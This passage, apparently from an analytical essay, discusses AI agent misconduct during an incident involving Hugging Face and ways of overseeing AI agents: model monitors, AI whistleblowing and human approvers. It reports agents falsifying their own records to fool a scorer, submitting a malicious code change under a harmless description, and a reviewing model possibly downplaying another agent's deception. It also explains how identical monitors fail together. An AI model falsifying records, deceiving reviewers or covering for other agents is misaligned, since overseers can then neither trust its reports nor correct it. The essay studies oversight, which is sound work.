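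The overseer also needs access to the model. METR's investigators couldn't question the main model because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

Developers can also have one model watch another. OpenAI says the monitoring system it has since introduced, which examines agents' reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. In preliminary tests, a reviewing model that OpenAI offers to customers would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record it examined. This suggests that a model from the same developer can help detect cheating when it is assigned to review the work and gains nothing from the cheating. But OpenAI was testing its own products on an attack it already knew about, and the agents had not been trying to evade these monitors.

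METR's experience is less encouraging. Its investigators often found that Sol uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under a harmless description. The copy of Sol that wrote up the case didn't make clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive. METR had a second copy review the case, and that copy suggested that the first may have overstated how concerning the behaviour was.

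METR didn't catch Sol lying and says it is generally unreliable at this kind of analysis, so this may be poor judgment rather than an attempt to shield another model. But METR couldn't rule out deliberate deception, especially since Sol had itself taken part in the attack. A human investigator with the same connection to the suspects would normally have to step aside. A model from another developer would be more independent, but OpenAI would have to let a competitor's system read its confidential records.

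The best evidence came from the agents' own records. METR could trace well over 95 percent of the relevant messages to the agents that wrote them, and read the reasoning behind them. The agents had tried hard to falsify these records, mostly to fool the scorer. At least 96 of them misrepresented some of their actions, but METR found only small, obvious trials, and no case in which an agent had altered an earlier part of its record. More capable agents might falsify their records more extensively and less obviously, and might alter earlier parts too. They might also reveal less in their written reasoning. In July the agents stated their intentions plainly there, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to read it.

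### Should developers train models to report?

Models sometimes report wrongdoing without being told to. *AI Snitches Get Glitches* (2026) cites recent evaluations in which AI agents escalated concerns or blew the whistle, and a test called SnitchBench that measures how often agents contact government authorities or the media when they see evidence of great harm. But agents that report wrongdoing in a staged case may not do so in a real one, and none of the agents came forward in July.

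An AI informant has no career or friendships to lose by reporting, and it may see every document in a company. If AI replaces most of a firm's staff, a model trained to report could replace some of the informants who were among them.

The strongest practical objection is the number of false alarms. Suppose a model handles 10 million tasks a day, 100 of which involve serious wrongdoing (invented figures). It reports 90 of these, along with one in every thousand innocent tasks. The authorities receive about 10,000 reports a day, of which fewer than one in a hundred is correct. A human informant usually knows the business and the people in it, while an AI may see one odd file without its context. Someone could also plant false evidence to make the model report a rival, and a trick that works on one copy of the model will probably work on the rest.

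Another objection is privacy. People would have to assume that any AI they used might inform on them, and some, including people who have done nothing wrong, would stop telling it things it needs to know. A government could also use AIs that inform on their users to find dissidents. Some would also object that a model trained to act against its user on its own judgment is harder to control, and that its judgment may be bad.

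Even if reporting worked well, a gamer could choose a model that doesn't report. Unless the law required every model to report or the overseer chose the model, training one company's model to report would mostly catch people who hadn't thought about which model they were using.

These objections are much weaker when an agent reports other AI agents to the people responsible for them. The report goes to the developer rather than the police or the newspapers. The developer already has a right to see what its agents are doing, and its staff can check the records before they act. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when its monitors find concerning activity, and expects them to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Giving every agent a simple way to report would at least remove the excuse that there was nobody to tell. It wouldn't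 help if agents think reporting isn't their job, or if the developer doesn't want to receive the reports.

### When insiders still limit an AI

People remain a check on an AI only if it needs them and they understand enough of what they see. Independent AI informants could replace them as a check. The next table compares these possibilities for a single scheme, using invented figures. Each person who understands the scheme has a 1 percent chance of exposing it within a year, independently of the others.

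| Who could expose the scheme | Chance of exposure within a year |
|---|---|
| 500 people who understand it | 99% |
| 20 people who understand it | 18% |
| 20 people, each with a one in ten chance of understanding it | 2% |
| 500 copies of a model that all behave alike, with a 1% chance of reporting | 1% |
| Three independent AI monitors, each with a 30% chance of reporting | 66% |
| Three AI monitors that all behave alike, with a 30% chance of reporting | 30% |

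A few independent monitors can do far more than hundreds of copies. But a monitor outside the scheme has to recognize it, as an auditor does, so its 30 percent would shrink as the gamer became more capable. An AI that took part already knows about the scheme, so the difficulty is getting the AI to disclose it.

A law could keep people necessary by requiring a named person to approve certain actions. To preserve the check, the law would also have to ensure that this person understood the action and had time to investigate it, which would reduce the savings from automation. The approver would often depend on the AI's explanation, which could be misleading. Physical work is harder to misrepresent, since a driver can see what is in the lorry.

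The overseer would also have to choose the monitors, because a gamer would choose ones that don't report gaming, just as it would if the monitors were people.
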